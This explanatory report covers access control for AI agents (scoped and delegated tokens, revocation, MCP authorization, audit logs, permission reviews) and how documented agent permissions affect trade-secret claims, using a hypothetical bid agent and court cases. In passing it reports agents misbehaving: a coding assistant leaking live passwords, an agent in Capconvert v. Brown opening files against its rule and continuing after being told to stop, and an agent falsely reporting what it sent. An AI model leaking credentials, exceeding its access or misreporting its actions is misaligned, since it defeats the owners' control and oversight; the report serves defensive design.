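An agent with its own identity can still take some of its permissions from the user. ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control* (2026), the documentation for a business software platform, describes "role masking", in which an administrator lists the roles an agent may inherit. The agent inherits a role only if the user has it and it is on the list. If Ana also has a role that lets her delete old customer records, the firm can leave that role off the list.

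**Short-lived tokens.** In OpenAI's design, a user's request creates a task token that identifies the user, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The software around the model exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. The software keeps these credentials out of the model's context, so the model can't reveal them in an answer.

**Temporary elevation** gives an agent extra access for a task that needs it, then returns the agent to its usual permissions. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

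**Delegation.** When an agent passes work to another agent, the second should get the same scope or less. If S₀ is the scope of the user's grant and S₁, S₂ and so on are the scopes of successive agents, then

S<sub>n</sub> ⊆ … ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that enforce this cryptographically. An agent can add restrictions to a token before passing it on, but can't remove any. For example, the bid agent could give a translation agent a token that opens one draft but not the contracts. These tokens don't enforce limits that several agents share.

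**Revocation.** Suppose the agent gets a 15-minute token at 10:00 and an administrator revokes its access at 10:02. If the contract system checks only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, the agent can keep reading contracts until 10:15. With an eight-hour token, it could continue until 18:00. The contract system could instead check every request with the token server, but requests would take longer and would fail if that server were down.

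Delegation makes revocation harder. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that removes individual links between agents but lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another valid path to it remains. This avoids disrupting other teams, but if the translation agent has been compromised, the firm has to find and cut every path to it.

**Work already under way.** OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A stopped agent may leave behind a valid token, and an agent without a token may still have work in progress elsewhere. Suppose the firm revokes the bid agent's access when it has three proposals outstanding:

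- The first is still in the firm's own queue, so the sending tool can block it.
- The second has gone to a customer's purchasing site, but no confirmation has come back. The firm has to ask the site whether the proposal arrived. Until it knows, Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and counting it against any limit.
- The third has reached the customer. The firm can withdraw the offer if the law and its terms allow, but it can't make the customer forget the price.

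Microsoft advises firms to practise disabling an agent, replacing its credentials and reversing its mistakes before they need to do so in an emergency.

### What the Model Context Protocol's rules cover

The rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised in July, are optional and apply to servers that an agent reaches over HTTP, the protocol used for web traffic. A server that runs on the same computer as the agent and exchanges data with it directly takes its credentials from the computer's environment instead. In November 2026, a coding assistant leaked live passwords that it had found in its computer's environment.

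If servers follow the rules, each token names the server it is for, and each server rejects tokens meant for other servers and doesn't pass on the ones it receives. A malicious connector therefore can't use the bid agent's token at the contract system, as long as that system checks which server the token is for.

If a token's scope is too narrow, the server should refuse the call and list the scopes it needs. The agent's software can then request a new token. The rules tell it to ask for its earlier scopes as well:

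S<sub>new</sub> = S<sub>old</sub> ∪ S<sub>required</sub>.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges as new information appears. Keeping the old scopes prevents an agent from losing access it still needs, but the token's scope then tends to grow during a task. Microsoft, by contrast, recommends dropping extra access once the work that needed it is done.

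Another rule can give an agent too much access from the start. If the server doesn't say which scopes a request needs, the agent's software should ask for every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, so the software will ask for too much if the list's author included more.

The rules don't specify how the server that issues tokens should decide whom to trust, and they have no equivalent of a permitted purpose or a label that follows data. A firm that adopts them still has to supply most of the bid agent's record itself.

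It also has to watch for new tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that almost all software that connects agents to MCP servers makes new tools available automatically. If an update adds a tool for deleting code repositories, agents can use it immediately without anyone's approval. The paper recommends a list of approved tools, with a notice to the user or administrator when a new one appears. GitHub's official server already offered more than 90 tools, so somebody has to decide which ones an agent needs.

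### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST hasn't yet issued a standard for agents' permissions. Its February 2026 concept paper asked how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session on the results.

NIST has since released a summary of the comments and begun a series of posts on agent identity. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared in October. In November, the project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, described the project as "potential" and was still inviting comments. The centre had not yet drafted a project description or decided whether to build a demonstration. The page now refers to "SI agents", where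 "SI" stands for super intelligence.

In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. A firm can apply them to the tokens its agents use, but they don't specify how much access a bid agent should have.

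### What a log has to contain

If a customer receives another customer's prices, the firm will want to know how it happened. Microsoft and OpenAI both list information that a log should contain. Combined and applied to the bid agent, their lists give an entry like this:

| Question | Information in the log |
|---|---|
| On whose behalf did the agent act? | Ana, for bid 212, under version 3 of the grant |
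| Which agent acted, and in what role? | The bid agent, with the proposal delivery role |
| What did it try to do? | Send version 4 of the proposal to the registered contact at 14:05 on 8 October |
| What did the check decide? | Allowed, because Ana approved version 4 at 13:58 |
| What happened? | The mail server delivered the message |
| Which other records belong to this action? | An identifier that also appears in the logs of the pricing tool and the mail server |

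The shared identifier lets an investigator follow one task through several systems. The log also needs to include refused requests, because a series of them may be the first sign of an attack.

Microsoft warns that saving only the model's answers produces an audit trail that looks complete but is useless for an investigation. The agent might say that it sent a proposal to the right person when it didn't. The enforcement point should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

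### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

An access review often looks for permissions that nobody uses. For an agent, the firm should compare three sets of permissions: those written in the agent's record (W), those its accounts have (G), and those that appear in the log (L).

| Set | Meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| G − W | The agent has access that nobody approved | Remove it, whether or not the agent has used it |
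| L − W | The agent has done something outside its record | Investigate |
| (W ∩ G) − L | The agent has approved access that it hasn't used | Ask the owner whether it is still necessary |
| L − G | The agent has done something its accounts don't permit | Look for another credential or a faulty check |

Suppose the firm reviews the bid agent's original account, which has 20 permissions because it can read, change, delete and export data in all five systems. The record lists only two as approved, reading customer records and reading contracts. According to the log, the agent has used both and has also read the price model and the design files.

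A review that compared only G and L would remove the 16 unused permissions but keep access to the design files, because the agent had used it. Comparing G and L with the record identifies 18 permissions to remove. The firm would have to set up the pricing tool before it removed the agent's access to the price model, or the agent couldn't price bids. The firm would also want to know why the agent had opened the design files.

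The period the log covers matters too, because a permission that the agent needs only for annual contract renewals will look unused in a three-month log. The log also omits permissions the agent has never tried to use, so the firm must get G from the systems and check it with test calls that should be refused. ServiceNow also recommends testing who can find and start an agent, since someone who can't open the contracts might be able to ask an agent to open them.

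Microsoft recommends requiring new approval when an agent's work changes substantially. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to change data after an update. The firm should block the new action until the owner has reviewed it.

### Costs

**Approval fatigue.** Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing the number of approval requests by letting one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision. Ana could approve version 4 of a proposal for one customer, and the agent could then upload it and send the covering email. If the price changed, the agent would have to ask again. OpenAI recommends that requests show the proposed effect and destination rather than just the name of a familiar tool. For example, "Send a price of €48,000 to this contact" is easier to judge than "Use email".

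**Blocked work.** OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push people towards less controlled tools. If the bid agent keeps failing, Ana might paste the contracts into a chatbot on her phone, where none of the firm's checks apply. A refusal should therefore show staff which rule blocked the request and what would justify an exception. AC4A does part of this by showing the user which permission is missing.

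**Secrets in logs.** OpenAI recommends limiting the sensitive content in logs by keeping references and details of each decision. The bid agent's log could store the proposal's version number instead of its text.

The firm could also store a hash, a short code calculated from the text, to show later which version the agent sent. This works for a long document, but if the text is a single margin, someone who can read the log could work it out by hashing each of the 1,001 possible margins and seeing which one matches. Using a secret key in the calculation prevents this, as long as people who can read the log don't have the key.

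## How documented agent permissions bear on trade-secret protection

If a rival gets hold of the price model, the bid agent's permission record and logs may become evidence in court. The firm would first have to prove that the model was a trade secret, which depends partly on what the firm did to limit access. It would then have to prove that somebody took or used the model wrongfully. The record can help prove both, but the rival can also use it against the firm.

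### The legal tests

The US definition is in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). It covers business, financial, scientific and technical information in any form, on two conditions:

- The owner has "taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret".
- The information has independent economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

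An owner can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), and most states have similar laws. Vinti and Choy point out that trade secrets, unlike patents, are not presumed valid, so the owner has to prove that the information qualifies. The price model probably meets the second condition, because a rival who knew the firm's margins could tell how far the firm could cut each price, so the argument would mostly be about the first condition.

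The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. This last condition was new to several member states, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive*. The Directive doesn't say which steps a company has to take.

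The two tests are similar. Neither lists required measures or mentions software that acts for a company. Under both, rivals may independently discover the same information. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that the Directive lets people study a product they have lawfully acquired. US law also permits reverse engineering. A customer may therefore work out the firm's discounts from the quotes it has received.

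### How courts weigh limits on access

*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991) is the classic US opinion on how much a company must do to protect its trade secrets. Rockwell made printing presses and kept the drawings for its replacement parts in a vault. Its 200 engineers could sign drawings out and copy them, and outside machine shops received copies to make the parts. Engineers and shops had to sign confidentiality agreements. The shops' agreements required them to return the drawings, but Rockwell never enforced this, and it let unsuccessful bidders keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies ended up outside the vault.

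A lower court ruled that Rockwell had no trade secrets because it had made only perfunctory efforts to protect them. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed the ruling and sent the case back. Judge Posner wrote that a company doesn't forfeit a secret by sharing it with a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose. He also wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security", so whether Rockwell should have done more depended on the costs and benefits. A ban on copying, for example, would have forced its engineers to share a single drawing.

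Posner's test can be written as an inequality, although he doubted that anyone could answer the question precisely. A company should take an extra precaution if

(p₀ − p₁) · L > C,

where p₀ is the chance of a leak without the precaution, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss from a leak, and C is the cost of the precaution, including any work it prevents. Removing the bid agent's access to source code and design files would take an administrator perhaps an hour and prevent no legitimate work, so almost any reduction in risk would justify it. The pricing tool is a closer call. Suppose it costs €20,000 a year and a leak of the price model would cost €2 million. If the tool cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 1%, it saves €40,000 and the firm should build it. If it cuts the chance only to 2.5%, it saves €10,000 and the firm could reasonably do without it.

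Precautions also help prove theft. Rockwell found 100 of its drawings in DEV's possession but couldn't show directly how they got there. Posner reasoned that the harder it was to obtain the drawings lawfully, the more likely somebody had taken them wrongfully.

Precautions make a rival's possession of a secret stronger evidence of theft only if they reduce the chance of lawful acquisition proportionally more than the chance of theft. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of stealing a firm's price model and a 2% chance of getting it lawfully, for example from a customer with no duty to keep it secret. If the rival has the model, theft is as likely as not. If the firm reduces the chance of theft to 1% and the chance of lawful acquisition to 0.2%, the odds of theft rise to 5 to 1. If the firm's agent might email margins to customers, lawful acquisition remains a plausible explanation.

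#### A shared drive open to anyone who asked

The closest precedent for an AI agent with undefined access concerns access by people. In *Abrasic 90 Inc. v. Weldcote Metals, Inc.* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois denied an injunction to the grinding-disc manufacturer CGW. CGW's former president had joined a competitor and kept files on CGW's prices, suppliers and customers.

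CGW stored the files on a shared drive that about 39 of its 108 employees could open. The IT manager gave access to office staff who asked for it, without checking which files they needed, and they could copy, print or email anything they found. For years, CGW told employees to use the same password. A new IT manager later proposed restricting access to certain files, but CGW didn't do it.

The judge accepted that some of the information could have been a trade secret, including a spreadsheet with the profit margin on every product, but CGW had done "virtually nothing to protect that information". CGW argued that no computer security would have stopped its most senior staff from taking the files. The judge doubted this and said it was beside the point, because the test was whether CGW's measures were consistent with the value it claimed for the information. By the same reasoning, the bid-agent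 firm couldn't dismiss its agent's excess access as irrelevant just because the leak had happened another way.

The case doesn't show how much the open drive mattered by itself, because CGW also hadn't marked the files as confidential and most of the people with access hadn't signed a confidentiality agreement. The judge counted the missing agreements among CGW's most fundamental omissions.

#### Protecting everything in the same way

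The judge thought perhaps the most telling evidence was that CGW had protected its margins no better than the public price catalogue on the same drive. Another court reached a similar conclusion in *Negative, Inc. v. McNamara* (2025), according to the law firm Mintz's *Tools of the Trade (Secrets)* (2026). A fashion company required multi-factor authentication and ended people's access when they left, but the court dismissed its claim because these measures didn't distinguish the alleged secrets from its other confidential information.

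This is hard to reconcile with *Rockwell*. Rockwell kept its secret drawings in the same vault as drawings it gave to customers, and put the same confidentiality notice on both. The appeals court still thought a jury could find its measures reasonable. One explanation is that Rockwell protected everything strictly, whereas CGW's protections were weak throughout. Posner also worried that owners would be in an impossible position if courts penalised them both for marking too many documents and for marking too few.

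If an agent uses one account for every system, all the firm's information gets the same weak protection. A record showing that the agent may read contracts but not the price model is evidence that the firm has decided which information matters most.

#### Access limits and confidentiality agreements

Technical limits may not be enough to protect a trade secret without agreements. The law firm McGuireWoods describes a ruling against Superb Motors, which had protected a customer list with firewalls, usernames and passwords. The court wanted explicit contractual protection, such as confidentiality agreements.

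A company may get past the first stage of a trade-secret lawsuit with confidentiality agreements alone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* summarises a decision by the Fourth Circuit appeals court about software code. The court held that the claim could proceed because the owner alleged that it had required employees to sign such agreements. It stressed that reasonable measures depend on the secret and its context. A company with good agreements and a badly configured agent may therefore be in a better position than one with a well-configured agent and poor agreements.

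*Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022) shows how letting someone else decide who gets access can undermine a company's trade-secret claim. Turret Labs had developed software for handling air cargo and let Lufthansa's cargo business approve its users. It alleged that a competitor posed as a freight forwarder, got access through Lufthansa and copied the software. Turret Labs pointed to its passwords and to servers in monitored cages. But the server security was largely irrelevant if Lufthansa could let someone in to see how the software worked, and Turret Labs didn't allege that Lufthansa or any user had to keep the software confidential. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of its claim.

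The order has no precedential effect, and the court considered only what Turret Labs had alleged. The order still suggests a weakness in the bid agent's original setup. Because the agent opens the price model for any salesperson who asks, finance has lost control over who sees the margins. Unlike Lufthansa, which could have signed a confidentiality agreement, an agent can't sign one, although the people who use it and the company that hosts its model can.

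### Does an undefined agent weaken the claim?

The argument for writing down an agent's permissions runs as follows:

1. The owner of a trade secret must take reasonable measures to protect it.
2. Limiting access to people who need it is standard evidence of such measures.
3. An agent with undefined permissions is outside those limits.
4. Such an agent therefore weakens the owner's claim.

The statute requires a firm to take reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets, but it doesn't require perfect security. Rockwell had obvious gaps and still won the right to a trial. If an opponent finds one agent with too much access, the court will weigh that fact along with everything else the firm did.

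Need-to-know limits count in a trade-secret owner's favour, but they are not always necessary, given the Fourth Circuit's decision, and they are not enough by themselves. In *Abrasic*, the judge quoted an earlier opinion that called need-to-know passwords "a step in the right direction". The legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) lists need-to-know restrictions among the measures that courts have accepted as evidence, along with agreements, training, labels and rules for returning documents.

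The premise that the agent is outside the limits is the weakest, because an agent's permissions can be narrow in practice even if nobody has documented them. If a salesperson's agent has only delegated access and no memory shared with finance, it can't open the price model, so finance's limit still holds. Documenting these restrictions would make the limit easier to prove but wouldn't change who can see the margins. If the agent uses a service account that opens everything, the limit fails whether or not anyone has documented the agent's permissions.

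Even then, the agent's ability to open a file doesn't mean that anyone has learned what is in it. A backup program also opens every file. What matters is who can receive the information through the agent, and there are several possibilities:

| Who receives the margins | Likely effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because the agent uses them only to calculate a price | Little, although the unused access still needs a justification |
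| Salespeople who have agreed to keep prices confidential | The margins are still secret from rivals, but the firm's need-to-know limit looks less convincing |
| A company that hosts the model and has agreed to keep inputs confidential | Probably little, since Rockwell could share drawings with machine shops on similar terms |
| A customer with no duty of confidentiality | Serious, because a rival could then get the margins from the customer lawfully |

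Internal access is different from public disclosure, but Vinti and Choy warn that storing an AI tool's output where employees outside the need-to-know group can read it could still put trade-secret status at risk.

An accidental disclosure to a customer may be partly recoverable. Under §1839(5), someone who acquired a secret by accident or mistake can still be liable for using or disclosing it if, before materially changing their position, they learned that it was a secret and that it had reached them by mistake. The firm would need to notice the agent's error and warn the customer quickly, which it can do only if the log contains what the agent sent. But courts are unlikely to be sympathetic if the accident was careless. In *Snyder v. Beam* (2025), according to Mintz, a man accidentally sent colleagues a list of more than 40,000 brokers as an extra tab in spreadsheets, without a password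 or any marking. The appeals court called his conduct unreasonable and ruled against his trade-secret claim.

The bid agent's original account weakens the firm's trade-secret claim, but how much depends on the firm's other protective measures. If the firm has signed agreements, labelled its secrets and trained its staff, the agent's access is one point against it among several in its favour. If its case rests mainly on having limited access to the finance team, the agent's access undermines its main evidence.

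The damage may also differ between secrets. The agent had to use the price model in some form to do its job, so the firm can at least explain that access. It has no such explanation for the design files, which the agent could open only because nobody had checked its access. In a lawsuit over a stolen design, the opponent could ask why software for writing proposals was able to open the file.

### When a written record hurts its author

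An opponent can also hold the firm to its own permission record. If the firm recorded that the agent's owner would review the agent's access on 15 January and nobody did, it has documented both what it thought was necessary and its failure to do it.

*Abrasic* offers some support for this concern. CGW's contracts required independent sales representatives to return its property when they left, and the judge noted the lack of evidence that CGW had ever made sure they did. The judge also said that CGW's failure to adopt the new IT manager's "modest suggestions" further undermined its claim. Neither example is quite the same as breaking a written access policy, and no ruling has turned up in which such a breach decided a trade-secret case.

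*Rockwell* supports the opposite conclusion. Rockwell openly ignored its return clause, but it had a business reason, because the machine shops would need the drawings again if it reordered a part. The bid-agent firm should therefore record its reasons for exceptions when it makes them. "Review postponed to 1 March because the agent is switched off until then" is much easier to defend than an unexplained missed date.

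The firm should also avoid promising more in the record than it can enforce. It should describe the bid agent's ban on hinting at other customers' prices as an instruction. If it presents the ban as a technical control, one careless proposal will make the record look false.

Keeping no record of an agent's permissions is also risky. The agent's account settings would still show what it could open, and the firm would have no evidence that it had considered those settings. The judge in *Abrasic* treated the lack of any real confidentiality policy as a failing in itself.

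### What lawyers advise

Several law firms have published advice on agents and trade secrets, and they mostly agree on limiting access and keeping evidence of it. The firms sell this advice, and some of their warnings also serve as advertising.

Vinti and Choy argue that the question of reasonable measures increasingly extends to "machine-authorized access and behavior". In their view, a company now has to define what its AI systems may retrieve, combine, store, monitor and transmit, as well as control what employees type into a model. They recommend limits on agents' autonomy, approval for actions that involve sensitive information, and periodic reviews of connectors, partly because of agent sprawl. They also suggest preparing a file for an emergency injunction, with a description of each secret and evidence of the measures that protect it.

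Baker Donelson's *The Invisible Insider* advises companies to let agents query trade-secret repositories only on behalf of employees with a documented need, and to enforce this in the system that holds the data. It also recommends keeping every prompt, output and tool call that involves those repositories for at least three years, in a format that nobody can overwrite.

Such a log would be good evidence, but it would also contain a second copy of the secrets. Vinti and Choy warn that logs and backups can preserve trade secrets for far longer than a company intended, and they recommend removing sensitive fields where possible. Storing the content separately from the general log would let a firm retain it under tighter restrictions.

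In Robertson's *Proprietary AI data labels are often unprotected trade secrets* (2026), Matthew Kohel of Saul Ewing says that companies often give agents access to unnecessary files for convenience. He recommends restricting employees to the data they need and monitoring who opens sensitive information. ACC's *Protecting Company Trade Secrets in the Age of AI*, by lawyers at Phelps Dunbar, advises keeping records of training, policies, access controls and vendors' certifications. Troutman's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) recommends checking AI vendors specifically and keeping the most sensitive information out of AI systems the company can't control. It says that courts look at what a company and its employees actually did, so written policies won't help much if nobody followed them.

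Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* says that an AI system may inherit permissions that have accumulated for years, so a company may want to audit them before connecting the system. It adds that role-based limits need constant maintenance as jobs and systems change, and that some platforms may not support these limits.

Gershenson and Pope expect that courts may want logs and narrower credentials from companies with public-facing AI products. They also warn of an arms race in which companies spend ever more on protecting information instead of creating valuable information. This concern is close to Posner's worry about extravagant precautions, and it is a good reason not to adopt every precaution that law firms recommend.

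### What courts have said about agents so far

None of this guidance cites a ruling on whether an agent's permissions count for or against its owner's secrecy measures. No such ruling had been found by early December 2026, although an unreported or very recent one may exist. The guidance relies instead on older cases about people, passwords and shared drives.

The closest case is *Capconvert v. Brown*, in the federal court for Northern California. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, accused a former employee of using its trade secrets to build a competing business. Tushnet's *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026) describes a document from the case that was apparently a prompt to an AI agent. According to the document, the agent had broken its most important rule, which was supposedly never to open Capconvert's files. Another bot allegedly disputed this. The court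 granted a preliminary injunction in May 2026 after finding that Capconvert was likely to succeed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

In July a magistrate judge found that Brown and his company had violated an earlier restraining order, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The order barred them from using any bot they had developed, trained or prompted with Capconvert's information. Brown said he had told the agent to stop working and disable its scheduled jobs, and he blamed a background process for the continued access. The judge wrote that Brown's distinction between his own conduct and his agents' "rings hollow".

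The ruling supports treating instructions to an agent as a weak control, because the person who gave them was still responsible for what the agent did. But it concerned a specific court order and the agents of the party accused of taking secrets, so it doesn't establish whether a trade-secret owner must restrict its own agents, or how tightly.

Cases about public chatbots involve information given to an outside company, whereas an agent can have too much access without any information leaving the firm. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (2026), a woman claimed trade secrets in methods she had developed with ChatGPT. The court dismissed her claim because she hadn't alleged any reasonable measures to keep the methods secret, according to an article published by EACCNY, a European-American chamber of commerce in New York. The case matters for the bid agent mainly if the company that hosts its model hasn't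 agreed to keep inputs confidential.

According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026), no reported decision has directly addressed whether a secret becomes "readily ascertainable" if people can get it out of a generative AI tool. That question is separate from the US test's other requirement, that the owner take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. *United States v. Heppner* also addresses a separate issue, legal privilege, which protects certain communications from disclosure in court.

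### Proving that someone exceeded their permission

A permission record can also help the firm show that an employee or outsider misappropriated a secret. Under §1839, misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. It also includes using a secret without consent after acquiring it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret or "limit the use" of it. A salesperson who had permission to see a price can therefore still be liable for using it to help a rival.

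US computer-crime law treats this situation differently. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to exceed authorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a man had used a government database for personal reasons, although his instructions allowed only work use. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off-limits to them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren had access to the database, so using it for an improper reason wasn't a crime under this law.

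Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, says the court's test is whether a gate is up or down. A person violates the CFAA by getting past a closed gate, but not merely by breaking a promise about how to use an open one. In a footnote, the court left open whether contracts and policies can count as gates or only technical barriers can. Kerr thinks the right test is authentication, such as a password.

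Suppose Ana's colleague Ben wants the firm's margins so he can take them to a rival. The two laws could apply like this:

| What Ben does | Computer-crime law | Trade-secret law |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a finance analyst's password to open the price model | Probably a violation, because he got past a closed gate | Probably misappropriation by improper means |
| Gets margins from an agent that will answer him, although he has agreed to use it only for bids | Probably no violation, although the footnote leaves some doubt | Probably misappropriation, because he broke a duty to limit their use |
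| Gets margins from an agent that will answer him, with no agreement or rule against it | Probably no violation | Doubtful, because he may have had no duty and the margins may not qualify as a secret |

An enforced record limits what the agent can access and sets out in writing what people may do with the access that remains. But a purpose written in an administrator's file gives Ben a duty only if he knows about it or has reason to know, so the firm should tell users in writing what the agent is for and which information is confidential.

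The agent may also need permission from outside the firm. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned an AI agent that used Amazon accounts on behalf of their owners. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found at a preliminary stage that continued access after a website has prohibited agents may be illegal, even if the user agreed to it. The case was on appeal in March 2026. If the bid agent uploads proposals to customers' purchasing sites, its record should note whether each site allows agents, because a salesperson's approval may not be enough.

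#### Logs as proof

Quinn Emanuel considers logs made as events happen potentially the most powerful evidence in a trade-secret case, because they are hard to fabricate and don't depend on a witness's credibility. They can also reveal a pattern, such as an employee asking an agent about a different part of a secret each day, with no single request large enough to trigger an alarm. Requests unrelated to the employee's job may be evidence that the misuse was deliberate. If it was wilful and malicious, US courts can award additional damages of up to twice the actual damages.

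If the log records only the bid agent's service account, the firm can prove that the agent opened the price model but not who asked it to.

The same logs can help the other side, for example if they show that the agent gave margins to 30 salespeople. Deleting them once a dispute has begun could make the firm's position worse. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025), a bulletin on recent cases, reports that a court imposed sanctions for destroying internal documents that could have helped prove access to an alleged secret. The firm should set its retention period in advance and suspend deletion when it expects a lawsuit.

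### The bid-agent firm in court

Suppose Ben leaves in February 2027 for a rival, which soon undercuts the firm on its most profitable products. The firm sues and claims the price model as a trade secret. The firm has five finance analysts and 40 salespeople, all of whom have signed agreements to keep prices confidential. The price model has a password and a confidentiality label, and only the analysts can open it directly.

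**Without an enforced record**, the bid agent still uses the account that opens all five systems. The firm tells the court that it restricted the margins to five people. The rival's lawyer shows that 40 more people could get the margins by asking the agent, and compares the firm to CGW with its shared drive. The firm replies that everyone had signed an agreement, which wasn't true at CGW, and that Rockwell let 200 engineers copy its drawings. This reply may well be enough to get the case to trial.

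The firm then has to prove what Ben did. The log shows that the agent's account opened the price model 3,000 times in the past year, but not who was using the agent. Ben says he estimated the prices from experience and from talking to customers. The agent's answers might have contradicted this, but nobody kept them.

**With an enforced record**, the agent can use only the pricing tool and can't open the price model. Each log entry names the salesperson and the bid. In his last two weeks, Ben requested 900 prices for a 12-product bid, varying the quantities in a way that would reveal how the firm's discounts work.

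The tool allowed every request because the bid was open and Ben was on its team. After *Van Buren*, the firm would probably struggle to show that he committed a computer crime. But Ben had signed a notice saying that the tool was only for preparing open bids, and 900 requests for 12 products are hard to explain as bid preparation. The firm still has to connect those requests to the rival's prices, and the rival can argue that it worked them out from customers' quotes.

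The rival's lawyer would also use the record, because it set no limit on the number of prices a salesperson could request. A limit of 500 would have stopped Ben partway through. The firm can show that it reviewed the agent's access on 14 January, because the token server would otherwise have stopped the agent the next day. The head of sales operations had considered a limit and rejected it, noting that the largest bids need more than 1,000 prices and that salespeople would have to wait for finance to approve the rest. A jury might still think the firm should have set a limit for smaller bids, but the head of sales operations had made and explained the decision before Ben left.
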